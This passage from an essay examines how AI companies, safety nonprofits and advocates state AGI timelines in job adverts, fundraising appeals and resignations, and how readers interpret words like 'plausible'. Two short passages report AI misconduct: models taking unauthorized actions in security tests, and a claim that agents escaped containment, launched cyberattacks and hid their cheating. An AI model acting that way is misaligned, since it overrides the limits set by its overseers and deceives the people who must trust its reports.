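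The newsletter *AISN 14* explained that OpenAI treated superintelligence as a step beyond AGI. AGI was therefore at least as likely as superintelligence by 2030, so applicants could infer that OpenAI thought AGI might come before the date in the announcement.

Six weeks earlier, Sutskever and two other OpenAI leaders had published a statement on governing superintelligence, in which they wrote that AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, or by 2033. The date in the hiring announcement was about three years before that, but the two statements don't conflict because both described only what was possible.

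The four-year goal was more ambitious than Leike's own account of the work. He said in an interview that summer that he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that the first problem to solve was aligning the next generation of models.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI's leaders still thought superintelligence could be near. That September the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it might be "a few thousand days" off, which would mean between March 2030 and December 2032 if he meant 2,000 to 3,000 days. People who had changed fields to join the team had more reason to complain about how little time and computing power they got than about the forecast.

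In December 2025 Altman advertised for a head of preparedness to lead OpenAI's work on severe risks from its models. He cited the models' effects on mental health and their growing skill at finding security flaws, but gave no date for AGI. Two months earlier he had announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An applicant would want to know about that goal, because meeting it would leave about two years to prepare for a system that could speed up everything else. But a company may set a goal that it expects to miss, so we can't use the comparison rule to judge whether the advertisement conveyed less urgency than Altman felt.

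### Anthropic's dates

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, sets out the company's reasons for existing. It is an obvious document for a safety researcher to read before applying, though it is not a job advertisement. The company wrote that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions and that this could start soon, "perhaps in the coming decade". It admitted that almost everyone who had made similar claims about their own work had been wrong, "often laughably so".

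Five months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that an AI that seemed like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. That is a much less demanding milestone than a new industrial revolution, so the two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the essay would have thought Anthropic expected slower progress than Amodei did.

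By 2025 the difference had grown, and Anthropic gave officials a more urgent account than it gave job applicants. In March, it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use any software a person can, works on its own for days or weeks, and can operate laboratory equipment through digital connections. This matched what Amodei had said in January about AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. Anthropic's job advertisements that year opened with its mission of building reliable AI systems that people can interpret and steer. Its advertisement for alignment researchers mentioned risks from powerful future systems but gave no year.

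Amodei later became less definite about the date, writing in January 2026 that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away but could also be considerably further off. The earliest dates hardly changed, but he wrote "could" where the 2025 forecast had said "we expect". The period named in that forecast has a few months left. AI has produced major mathematical results since then, but Anthropic's definition of powerful AI requires the same level in most disciplines, including laboratory sciences such as biology.

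### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked Anthropic's staff and US adults mostly the same questions for *The AI expectations gap* (2026). Among those who responded, 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The samples were 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

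The 91% is the share of people who answered yes, not a probability, so it can include both researchers who think such a discovery is 55% likely and researchers who are certain of it. One discovery is also a much easier milestone than AI that matches Nobel winners in most fields, and 2030 is about three years later than the date Anthropic gave the government. The result therefore shows that short timelines are normal at the company, but not that the staff share its official date.

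The staff's answers about their own jobs suggest that some did not expect powerful AI by early 2027. More than half said AI could do at least 80% of their present work by 2030, while only 5% of US workers expected that of their own jobs. If powerful AI arrived in early 2027, it would have almost three years to take over work that people mostly do on computers. The staff who gave lower figures apparently expected slower progress, unless they thought that more than a fifth of their work, perhaps making decisions or persuading colleagues, would be beyond even that kind of AI.

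Sacher and colleagues also fed each person's answers into an economic model. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* reports median results for US growth in 2030 of 17.1% a year for staff and 5.4% for the public. The staff figure is close to the 20% to 30% that Cotra used to define transformative AI, although her definition was about the world economy. US growth has usually been 2% or 3% in recent decades, so the public's answers also imply a large change.

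The researchers think the gap reflects different experience of AI more than different ideas about the economy. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. Among those who used AI at work, 59% of staff said it cut the time for a task well suited to AI to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. This helps explain the staff's forecasts but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Many staff write software, which AI does unusually well, and they may be generalizing from their own work. A nurse or a site manager who expects less may be doing the same.

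The staff's forecasts also affect what a job at Anthropic is worth to a recruit. If the majority is right, someone who joins in 2027 would have about three years before AI could do most of the work that staff do now. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) describes a second Anthropic report from the same day, in which AI agents were working six times as many hours as the company's human employees and hiring for entry-level technical roles had fallen sharply. Students training for junior posts at such a company may find that those posts disappear before AGI arrives.

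### Google DeepMind's "plausible by 2030"

In an April 2025 paper on technical AGI safety, Google DeepMind researchers wrote that they were highly uncertain about timelines but found it plausible that powerful AI systems would arrive by 2030. They meant AI at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Two weeks earlier, 80,000 Hours had also called 2030 plausible, but for AI as good as the median skilled adult, which is a much easier milestone.

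Because AGI might come soon, the researchers planned to prioritize safety measures that the company could put in place quickly if it had to, over ones that would pay off only after many years of study. A recruit can learn more from this preference than from the timeline, because it shows what kind of work the team wants done.

Demis Hassabis, the head of the company, has been more specific than the paper, which used the word "plausible". In January 2026 he gave a 50% chance that a system with all the cognitive abilities people have would exist by the end of the decade. Two months before the paper came out, the team had advertised for research scientists and engineers. The advertisement began with the roles and the team's task of preventing severe harm from AI.

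### How a company's appeal differs from a charity's

Unlike MIRI, which can predict AGI but has little power over when it arrives, a company that builds AI can bring the date forward by spending more or push it back by stopping. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training in 2026 while they investigated cases in which their models had taken unauthorized actions during security tests. OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. When such a company tells a safety researcher that little time is left before AGI, the researcher can fairly ask why the company doesn't delay it.

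Frontier AI companies usually defend their decision not to pause by saying that a less responsible rival would build AGI first. If so, one company's pause would delay AGI only a little, and each company can honestly treat AGI's arrival date as mostly outside its control. But the argument applies equally to every company in the race, so it can't show that any particular one deserves a recruit's help.

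Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon also help companies sell shares and products. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan. These valuations make sense only if investors expect enormous profits, and AI that can do most office work within a few years would be one way to earn them. Customers may also prefer a supplier that seems close to AGI.

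In *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views on AI safety*, Matuschak objects that the company never discusses the incentives of its founders, funders or employees, all of whom have strong reasons to speed up. He thinks a claim to resist such pressure needs a much longer defense.

Unlike a donor to a charity, who loses money if the forecast is wrong, a recruit to a frontier company earns a high salary and usually receives shares. Anyone who joins because AGI seems near then has a financial interest in others believing it too. This makes employees' statements about when AGI will arrive less informative, even when the employees are honest.

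The suspicion of marketing applies more to claims that AGI is coming soon than to claims that it could kill everyone. Talk of extinction may attract safety researchers and suggest that a company's product is very powerful, but it also gives governments a reason to intervene and customers a reason to worry. Nolan writes that executives at both companies have tried to argue that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, which investors presumably want to hear.

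### Do the staff believe it?

The best evidence of sincerity comes from people who gave something up to act on their fears. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there, two months before his first shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Scoop*, 2026). He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but his resignation post criticized both companies, so he can hardly have written it to raise the price of those shares.

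Two employees who stayed then publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had asked in a July letter for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Someone talking up AGI only to raise the share price would have little reason to sign it.

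This evidence is limited because most of it concerns the danger of AGI rather than when it will arrive, and someone can sincerely fear AGI while expecting it in fifteen years. The anonymous survey answers on the probability of AGI by particular years, which could be compared with these public statements, haven't appeared. Staff may also choose their public words with the company in mind. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He said he was speaking only for himself, but disclosed that he had shown the explanation to the communications staff of both organizations before publishing it. His openness counts in his favor, as few others tell readers whether communications staff saw their statements first.

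Staff could be sincere about their timelines and still be wrong, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to apply to these companies and then spend their days with others who agree. But they also see unreleased models. Anthropic says that its research institute has "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess" and promises to report candidly on what it learns. If insiders do know more, their timelines deserve extra weight, but outsiders can't check how much until the company publishes the evidence. Taylor made this complaint about an unnamed AI organization in 2019.

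### The appeals to leave

Coxon announced his resignation on X late on 8 September and called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". By the next day the post had over 115 million views, probably far more than any AI safety recruitment text has had.

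Hubinger's confirmation covers a longer period than Coxon's claim. He wrote "Jacob is correct here" but put the risk at above 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, while Coxon's decade ends in 2029 or 2030. His figure doesn't separate out the risk in the first four years. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, or 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. But that survey set no deadline, so its answers could also cover a disaster as late as 2090.

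An estimate of extinction risk is also hard to convert into a date for AGI. Suppose that AI able to kill everyone, once built, has a 30% chance of doing so fairly quickly. A 10% risk by 2036 then requires about a 33% chance that such AI exists by that year (0.1 ÷ 0.3). If the 30% were 80%, a 12.5% chance would be enough. Hubinger could therefore hold this view with a median date for AGI well after 2036.

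Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon's post and was about to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that "within the next couple of years" people may be sharing the world with AI agents smarter than anyone alive. That would be by about 2028, somewhat later than Anthropic's 2025 date. Like Amodei in January, Benton presented this only as a possibility.

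On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio addressed an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Bengio (2026) asked them to consider whether to take part in an effort that might be pushing humanity toward the brink, and told those who truly put safety first that it was time to leave the frontier companies. He acknowledged that employees have a real reason to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with shipping the next model.

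| Person | What they wrote might happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon, leaving Anthropic | AI "could" kill everyone | End of the decade |
| Hubinger, staying at Anthropic | AI kills everyone, more than 10% likely | By about 2036 |
| Benton, leaving Anthropic | AI agents "may" be smarter than any human | By about 2028 |
| Bengio, asking others to leave | People lose control of AI | None given |

Bengio's urgency came from recent events. In September he had told the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and hidden their cheating, which he called an unprecedented threat (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Readers can check such claims against incident reports without having a view on when AGI will arrive. In 2023 Bengio forecast superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043, but his argument does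 not depend on which end of that range is right.

He has also changed his mind in public. In 2019 Taylor's critics named him among the leading researchers who thought AGI was far off. In his letter he describes this as a period of motivated reasoning, when he told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote so that he could keep doing work he loved. Motivated reasoning could now bias him toward thinking the risk is near. He also uses the letter to recruit for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work, and that it lacked "time, and people like you".

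The people leaving and the companies hiring mostly agree about when very powerful AI might arrive, but they disagree about where a worried researcher can do more good. Coxon told *Time* magazine that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and thought the best they could do was make their own part of it as safe as possible, even if they saw a decent chance of everything spiraling out of control. A near date makes that position more tempting, because existing companies would build the systems that matter and an outsider would have little time to build an alternative. For the same reason, critics of LawZero's approach worry that it will arrive too late. Bengio's offer looks better if AGI comes later, which may be why his letter asks for a slowdown as well as for recruits.

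## Fundraising appeals from 2020 to 2026

Frontier AI companies can pay safety researchers from investment and sales. Most nonprofits that want those companies to slow down depend on donations, so they have more to gain from telling donors that AGI is near. MIRI is one of the most pessimistic of these nonprofits, but it held no fundraiser between the end of 2019 and December 2025.

### Why MIRI stopped asking

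In a December 2024 status report, MIRI explained that donors had given generously in 2020 and 2021, and that it had then cut back its alignment research while it looked for a better plan. Its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. MIRI had meant to run a fundraiser in 2024, but it spent less than expected and its investments did well, leaving it with a projected $16 million, or just over two years' costs.

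In one report, MIRI described an extinction-level catastrophe as "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier AI research, but it did not use that prediction to press for immediate donations. It told readers "We aren't in urgent need of more funds", although it still invited donations. When a reader asked why donors should choose MIRI over other groups, a member of its communications team replied that it was reasonable to wait for a proper appeal the following year.

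### What its leaders said about dates

MIRI's 2024 strategy update announced a move from research to policy and public communication. In it, chief executive Malo Bourgon wrote that MIRI expected AI smarter than humans "soon". He explained in a footnote that AGI might well be only a few years away and no longer seemed likely to be 30 or more years away. MIRI had polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median estimate was 9 years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person estimated 52.

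MIRI's 2017 update did not give a number like this. The reconstruction from that update and the old FAQ gave a median between 2038 and 2044, so the researchers' forecast seems to have moved 6 to 12 years earlier over about six years. The new forecast was also about 15 years earlier than AI researchers' 2047 forecast for high-level machine intelligence from that same autumn, though the milestones differ.

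Yudkowsky's best-known remark on timing from this period is harder to use as evidence. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, he wrote on Twitter that he was pouring cold water on the hype. He guessed that scaling up ChatGPT would not produce AGI and that AGI would take surprisingly long. He added that parents conceiving that day "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". Such a child would start kindergarten in about September 2028.

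One critic later took "a fair chance" to mean 50%, which would make late 2028 Yudkowsky's median date for human extinction, about four years before his colleagues' median date for AGI itself. But "fair" could also mean 70%, "may" weakens the claim further, and the line is at least partly a grim joke. In December 2025, Yudkowsky said he had told Cotra that neither of them knew when AGI would come, and that he had called her timelines too long only because she would want to know in which direction he thought she was wrong.

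*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence using anything like current techniques and current understanding. The book doesn't predict when, or even whether, anyone will build it. A long enough delay could make the prediction irrelevant, because techniques and understanding might change first. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to name a year on the book's website, and MIRI was only slightly more specific in *The Problem*, where it treated arrival within two decades as likely.

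### The December 2025 appeal

When MIRI (2025) finally asked for money, it set a target of $6 million. It wanted two years of reserves at a projected $8 million a year, and it expected to have $10 million left at the end of December. The target therefore came from its budget and not from an estimate of how long the world had. The appeal contains these expressions of urgency:

| What MIRI wrote | Kind of claim |
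|---|---|
| The race to superintelligence "has put humanity on course for disaster" | Undated urgency |
| If anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die | Undated urgency, with a condition |
| The default outcome is lethal, but people can still prevent superintelligence | Undated urgency |
| The leading companies are "explicitly rushing" to create it, and the world needs to stop them | Undated urgency |
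| Much remains to be done before world leaders respond to "this suicide race" | Undated urgency |
| The number of concerned politicians is growing "by the day" | Window claim, about politics |
| The work is "incredibly high-priority" | Undated urgency |
| The next few years "may be an especially important window of opportunity" | Window claim |
| Humanity "has the ability to hit the brakes" | Undated urgency |
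| A grant would match the first $1.6 million given by 31 December | Fundraising deadline, unrelated to AGI |

MIRI gave no probability and named no year by which superintelligence could arrive. The only firm deadline was the end of the matching offer.

The sentence about the next few years is the closest thing to a timeline in the appeal, and MIRI didn't explain it. MIRI might have meant that politicians were newly willing to listen, since it reported that its conversations with them felt more productive than a year earlier. Or it might have meant that superintelligence could arrive soon afterward. The rest of the appeal supports the first reading and the 2023 poll supports the second, so either is consistent with MIRI's published views. In 2015 Soares had at least given donors his reasons for thinking early money was worth more.

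MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, like its earlier ones, left out the figure that would have alarmed donors most. In a poll two years earlier, most of MIRI's researchers had expected AGI within ten years, and someone trying to create panic could have cited that result. MIRI may have left it out because the poll was old, but a new one would have been easy to run.

According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the organization had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, until the fundraiser and two large later gifts roughly tripled its reserves. By mid-October, MIRI's recent updates included no new appeal, but the previous one didn't come until December, so another may still follow.

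### Other appeals from the same seasons

The AI Futures Project published both a well-known scenario and its authors' forecasts, so its appeals are the easiest to check. In spring 2025 it asked for between $1.9 million and $4.7 million to hire up to five people and continue through the end of 2026 (AI Futures Project, 2025). It told donors that society wasn't ready for AGI and that many influential people were barely paying attention. Neither claim included a date, but the appeal's main evidence of success was *AI 2027*, and a donor could easily have taken that title as the forecast.

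The group's correction appeared well down the page, in a list of possible projects to which it gave a 25% to 50% chance of becoming a priority. One was a new ending with longer timelines, to show that "we aren't confident in AGI by 2027 or soon after". This matched the forecasts of Kokotajlo (2028) and Lifland (2031), and it would have served donors better at the top of the page. Some donors evidently didn't need the correction. The researcher Neel Nanda made a token donation while noting that the scenario was substantially faster than he predicted, and described his gift as a bet on the team.

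On its 2026 donation page, AI Futures Project writes that both AGI and artificial superintelligence might arrive "within just a few years". This is consistent with the group's forecasts, since Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 27% in early 2026, according to Forethought.

The page also promotes the group's second scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents this as what should happen, not as a forecast, but a reader who compares the two titles could conclude that the group had moved its forecast 13 years later.

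In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, asked for $3.9 million to continue its work on AI-enabled coups and start on subjects such as space governance. It said money could be "unusually helpful at the moment" because it was in the middle of a hiring round with strong applicants and might not be able to afford them all. Forethought adds on its donation page that several institutes that worked on similar questions, including the Future of Humanity Institute, no longer exist.

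The closest published forecast is in an essay Ord wrote for Forethought a few months later. He gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI and about a 1 in 5 chance of it within five years. Forethought's staff may not agree with him, but its hiring argument doesn't imply an earlier date. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), another AI safety research group, likewise justified its request for $400,000 by citing its plans to expand and its target of 12 months of reserves.

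The campaign group PauseAI US asks supporters for effort as well as money. Its leader, Holly Elmore, asks people to call their representatives and support a pause. Her request gives no date for AGI, but she isn't hiding a forecast, because she thinks AI has basically reached AGI already. She also thinks the risk of catastrophe has been too high and too close for at least two years.

### The dispute over the title "AI 2027"

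In December 2025, eight months after the scenario came out, Yudkowsky wrote that its title had struck him as "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He thought the team had gained some short-term attention at the expense of more cooperative people. He had long been telling people to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs".

One author answered that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected before the launch. Yudkowsky said this may have been an error on his part. A colleague repeated that the scenario described a plausible course of events, close to the one the colleague considered most likely, and had never been a confident prediction. The colleague added that the team had said so on its website.

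*AI 2027* and its launch post did disclose that the scenario's timeline was not a median forecast. The site's first footnote explained that 2027 was no longer Kokotajlo's median. The launch post in Astral Codex Ten followed its headline with "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw about a 20% chance of events moving at least that quickly. The review *Thoughts on AI 2027* observed that, with one possible exception, nobody involved seemed to expect events to move as fast as they did in the story.

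Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began drafting in January 2024, and the draft was nearly finished when he moved it to 2028. The team considered shifting everything by a year but decided that this would take a lot of work without changing the lessons. They also held an internal survey on the name. The options included "What Superintelligence Looks Like", although its proposed web address was superintelligence2027.com. Kokotajlo had first wanted "What 2027 Looks Like", to follow his successful 2021 post about 2026.

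AI Futures Project has since published both lead forecasters' median dates for AGI:

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, at release | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The title's date was therefore one year earlier than Kokotajlo's median at release and four years earlier than Lifland's. The gap then grew until early 2026, when the forecasts moved to earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. If Kokotajlo's AGI date moved by the same amount, it would now be around mid-2029.

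Some readers thought that choosing the most likely year was a little disingenuous and that 2029 or 2030 would have been fairer. A co-author replied that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of a forecast is acceptable if the writers are open about it. By Alexander's estimate, 2027 narrowly passes that test. The co-author also gave some weight to warning people that things could get strange very soon, but said the title's potential to spread hadn't been an explicit consideration.

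Detailed scenarios also tend to give early dates for a technical reason. Suppose a project has five stages, each with a 70% chance of finishing on time and a 30% chance of finishing a year late. A writer who picks the most likely outcome at every stage will describe a project with no delays. That is the most probable single sequence, but it has only a 17% chance of happening (0.7⁵). The chance of exactly one delay, at any of the five stages, is 36%, so the most likely finishing date is a year later than the date in the story. A careful team can therefore write the most probable story it can think of and still give an earlier date than it expects.

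The footnotes don't answer Yudkowsky's objection, which was about what would happen in 2027. Ord made a similar point in his Forethought essay, writing that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" and predicting that some would dismiss the whole field when 2027 passed. The AI 2027 team shared this worry. It discussed renaming the scenario, but one member thought that was a lot of trouble to repeat something the team had said from the start. It also began work on a slower scenario for 2032. AXRP's *50*, a podcast interview with Lifland from August 2026, still included a segment called "Why superhuman AI in 2027?"

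Another participant thought the title would matter little. They argued that if AI is plainly transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will care that the story was a year or two early, and that if it isn't, calling it "AI 2029" wouldn't have saved the group's reputation. This seems to give too little weight to the cases in between, such as AGI arriving in 2031 after officials have spent years remembering a failed prediction. How much the title hurts the group's credibility won't be known before 2028.

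Yudkowsky isn't the best person to make this complaint. His critics pointed to his bet with Caplan and his kindergarten remark, and argued that he had implied a date around 2028 to 2030 while saying only that he didn't know. They thought Cotra deserved some credit for publishing a number that people could check. A joke about kindergarten can suggest a date much as a year in a title can, but it doesn't cite any evidence.

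### Should appeals leave dates out?

Elmore argues that AI safety advocates talk about timelines far too much. She thinks most changes in the forecasts shouldn't change what anyone does, and that a plan upset by every new model was too fragile to begin with. She has seen people abandon projects that might have peaked in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and end up with something worse. She says they forget that a project can do good in every year before AGI arrives, and that AGI may come later than the median forecast. She adds that dates frighten newcomers without telling them what to do, and lead listeners to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence of danger.

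She accepts that a good estimate can be useful for outreach, and gives *AI 2027* as an example. Her advice is roughly to pick a request that makes sense on any timeline, which still allows mentioning a year.

One reader agreed that people plan too rigidly around a median year but defended the forecasts. The reader argued that most people, including many who will make important decisions, don't expect anything dramatic from AI this decade, and that work giving forecasts an empirical basis has persuaded some of them, including people in government, to take AGI seriously. The reader added that a specific date can also stop people from feeling that disaster is vaguely inevitable, and that the models' dates are sometimes later than those heard at AI companies and at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area, so removing the models from public discussion could leave newcomers with only the more extreme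 rumors.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, gave the bluntest reply to Yudkowsky. *AI 2027* credits Habryka and two Lightcone colleagues with building and designing its website, so he was defending something he had helped to make. He thought people who believe AGI is very near should say so loudly and in public, so that others can respond with suitable urgency and everyone can see that the forecasters were wrong if it doesn't happen.

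But his rule applies to what people believe, and few of the *AI 2027* team had 2027 as their median. Following the rule strictly would have meant a title with a later year or a range. Ord, by contrast, advises people who take longer timelines seriously to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AGI comes late. An appeal can follow both the rule and Ord's advice by giving one probability for the near date and another for later ones, as Kokotajlo does when he publishes his whole distribution.

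Leaving out a date for AGI works best when the request would be the same in any year. Someone who supports an international halt to AI development can call a member of Congress whether AGI is due in 2029 or 2045. Omitting the date works less well for a donor deciding whether to give $50,000 now or invest it for ten years, or for a programmer whom MIRI is asking to change jobs. MIRI had a poll figure useful to both in the footnote to its 2024 strategy update, and could have added it, with the poll's date, to the 2025 appeal in one sentence.

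## How readers understand "plausible by 2030"

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours called AGI by 2030 plausible and suggested that readers consider whether they were acting in line with their "best-guess timelines". Readers who wanted to adopt the group's own best guess would have had to turn "plausible" into a number. Researchers have studied how people turn similar words into numbers for over half a century, mostly using intelligence estimates, everyday examples and climate reports.

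### What intelligence officers meant by "possible"

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalled that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds he had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80, and the highest was 80 to 20.

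Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only when they could give no odds, and he treated "could", "may" and "might" the same way. Under his rule, "AGI could arrive by 2030" means only that its arrival by then is neither certain nor impossible. He admitted that in ordinary speech "possible" often means a low probability, below 40%, 30% or 20%.

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, by Wark, reported a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Respondents chose a percentage for each expression, in steps of ten. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of respondents came within 10 points of the most common answer.

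| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Good chance | 70% | 81% |
| May | 50% | 73% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

The 50% figure for the vaguer words is partly a result of the method. If someone marked several adjacent figures, Wark recorded their average, so a person who thought "possible" covered everything from 10% to 90% would count as 50%. The figure may therefore combine people who took "could" to mean even odds with people who thought it didn't indicate any particular probability.

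A later synthesis of 20 studies, reported in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), also found that populations did not broadly agree about what "possible" means, although they did about most of the 52 expressions covered. Reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person tends to interpret a word consistently, but that interpretations vary greatly between people. A writer is therefore unlikely to notice this variation by rereading a draft.

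### Climate reports, with and without numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a scale that assigns probabilities to the phrases it uses. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "unlikely" means 33% or less. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, tested how the public reads these phrases, using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages.

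According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, about 10,000 people took part, and only 27% interpreted the phrases as the IPCC intended. This rose to 40% when the researchers also gave them the numbers. People tended to take the high-probability phrases to mean something less likely than the IPCC intended, and the low-probability phrases to mean something more likely. If readers of AGI appeals do the same, they will think a writer who says "plausible" and means 10% is claiming more than that, but they will understand one who means 40% fairly well.

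Numbers therefore helped, but 60% of participants still got the meaning wrong. The order of the word and the number may also matter. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word came first, people more often chose outcomes at the very end of the range or beyond it. When the number came first, their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one.

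### "Can" and "could" for the extreme case

Researchers have also studied which outcome people have in mind when they say that something "can" happen. In one experiment reviewed by Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, participants learned that a sample of batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. They said that a battery "will" last 1.5 hours but "can" last 3.5 hours, although as few as 5% to 10% of batteries lasted that long. Teigen reports the same pattern for "could", "may" and "possible".

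Listeners may not realize that the speaker has picked an extreme. In the five experiments in *It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle, 2018), people used "can" for the highest values in forecasts of warming, sea level and other climate issues, but still believed those values had a substantial chance of occurring. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes an even clearer case from an earlier study. Participants called a 45 cm rise in sea level "possible" when it had a frequency of 10%, then gave it a 50% chance.

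A forecaster who thinks AGI will arrive between 2029 and 2060 might complete the sentence "AGI could arrive by..." with a year close to 2029. People don't always choose the highest value, because their choice depends on their purpose. In one experiment, participants named the highest possible rent when talking to a landlord and the lowest when talking to a tenant. Someone warning about AGI has a reason to name the earliest date.

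This preference for extremes has limits. When Juanchich and colleagues let people choose both their own probability words and their own values, people named an extreme outcome in only about 15% of the statements. Most predicted the middle outcome, though they still overestimated its probability. In later experiments, participants judged middle predictions more useful and extreme ones more interesting. A fundraiser who chooses the most interesting date may therefore give donors a less useful one.

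### What carries over to AGI

None of these experiments asked people about AGI dates, and "plausible" was not among Wark's 41 expressions. The finding most likely to apply to "plausible by 2030" is that readers interpret such phrases differently, because this was true of both Cold War officials and members of the public in many countries.

The percentages are harder to apply to "plausible by 2030". Researchers could count wrong answers about the IPCC's phrases because the IPCC had published definitions, but "plausible" has no official meaning. Participants in the battery experiments also knew the full range of results, which readers of an AGI appeal don't.

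It's unclear whether readers would guess too high or too low a probability. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which the same phrase suggested a higher probability for common events than for rare ones, and for severe outcomes than for mild ones. AGI has never happened, which should lower readers' estimates, but it might kill everyone, which should raise them. In *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkukova and Teigen found that people thought side effects that "can" happen were more common than the intended benefits. If this applies to AGI, "could" may sound more probable in a safety group's warning than in a company's promise of new medicines.

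Readers also adjust for what they think the writer's motive is. Teigen notes that doctors sometimes say a tumor is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and that patients often recognize the understatement. Someone who thinks an AI safety group is softening bad news may read "plausible" as "probable", while someone who thinks the group is trying to recruit them may assume a lower probability.

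Researchers could test readers' understanding directly by showing several hundred people the 80,000 Hours sentence, asking what percentage probability it conveys, and comparing their answers with what the staff meant.

### What each phrase commits the writer to

| Phrase | What a reader may infer | What the writer has committed to |
|---|---|---|
| "Plausible by 2030" | A serious prospect, perhaps near even odds | The chance is worth taking seriously |
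| "Could arrive by 2030" | About 50%, or no particular odds | The chance is above zero |
| "May arrive by 2030" | Much the same as "could" | The chance is above zero |
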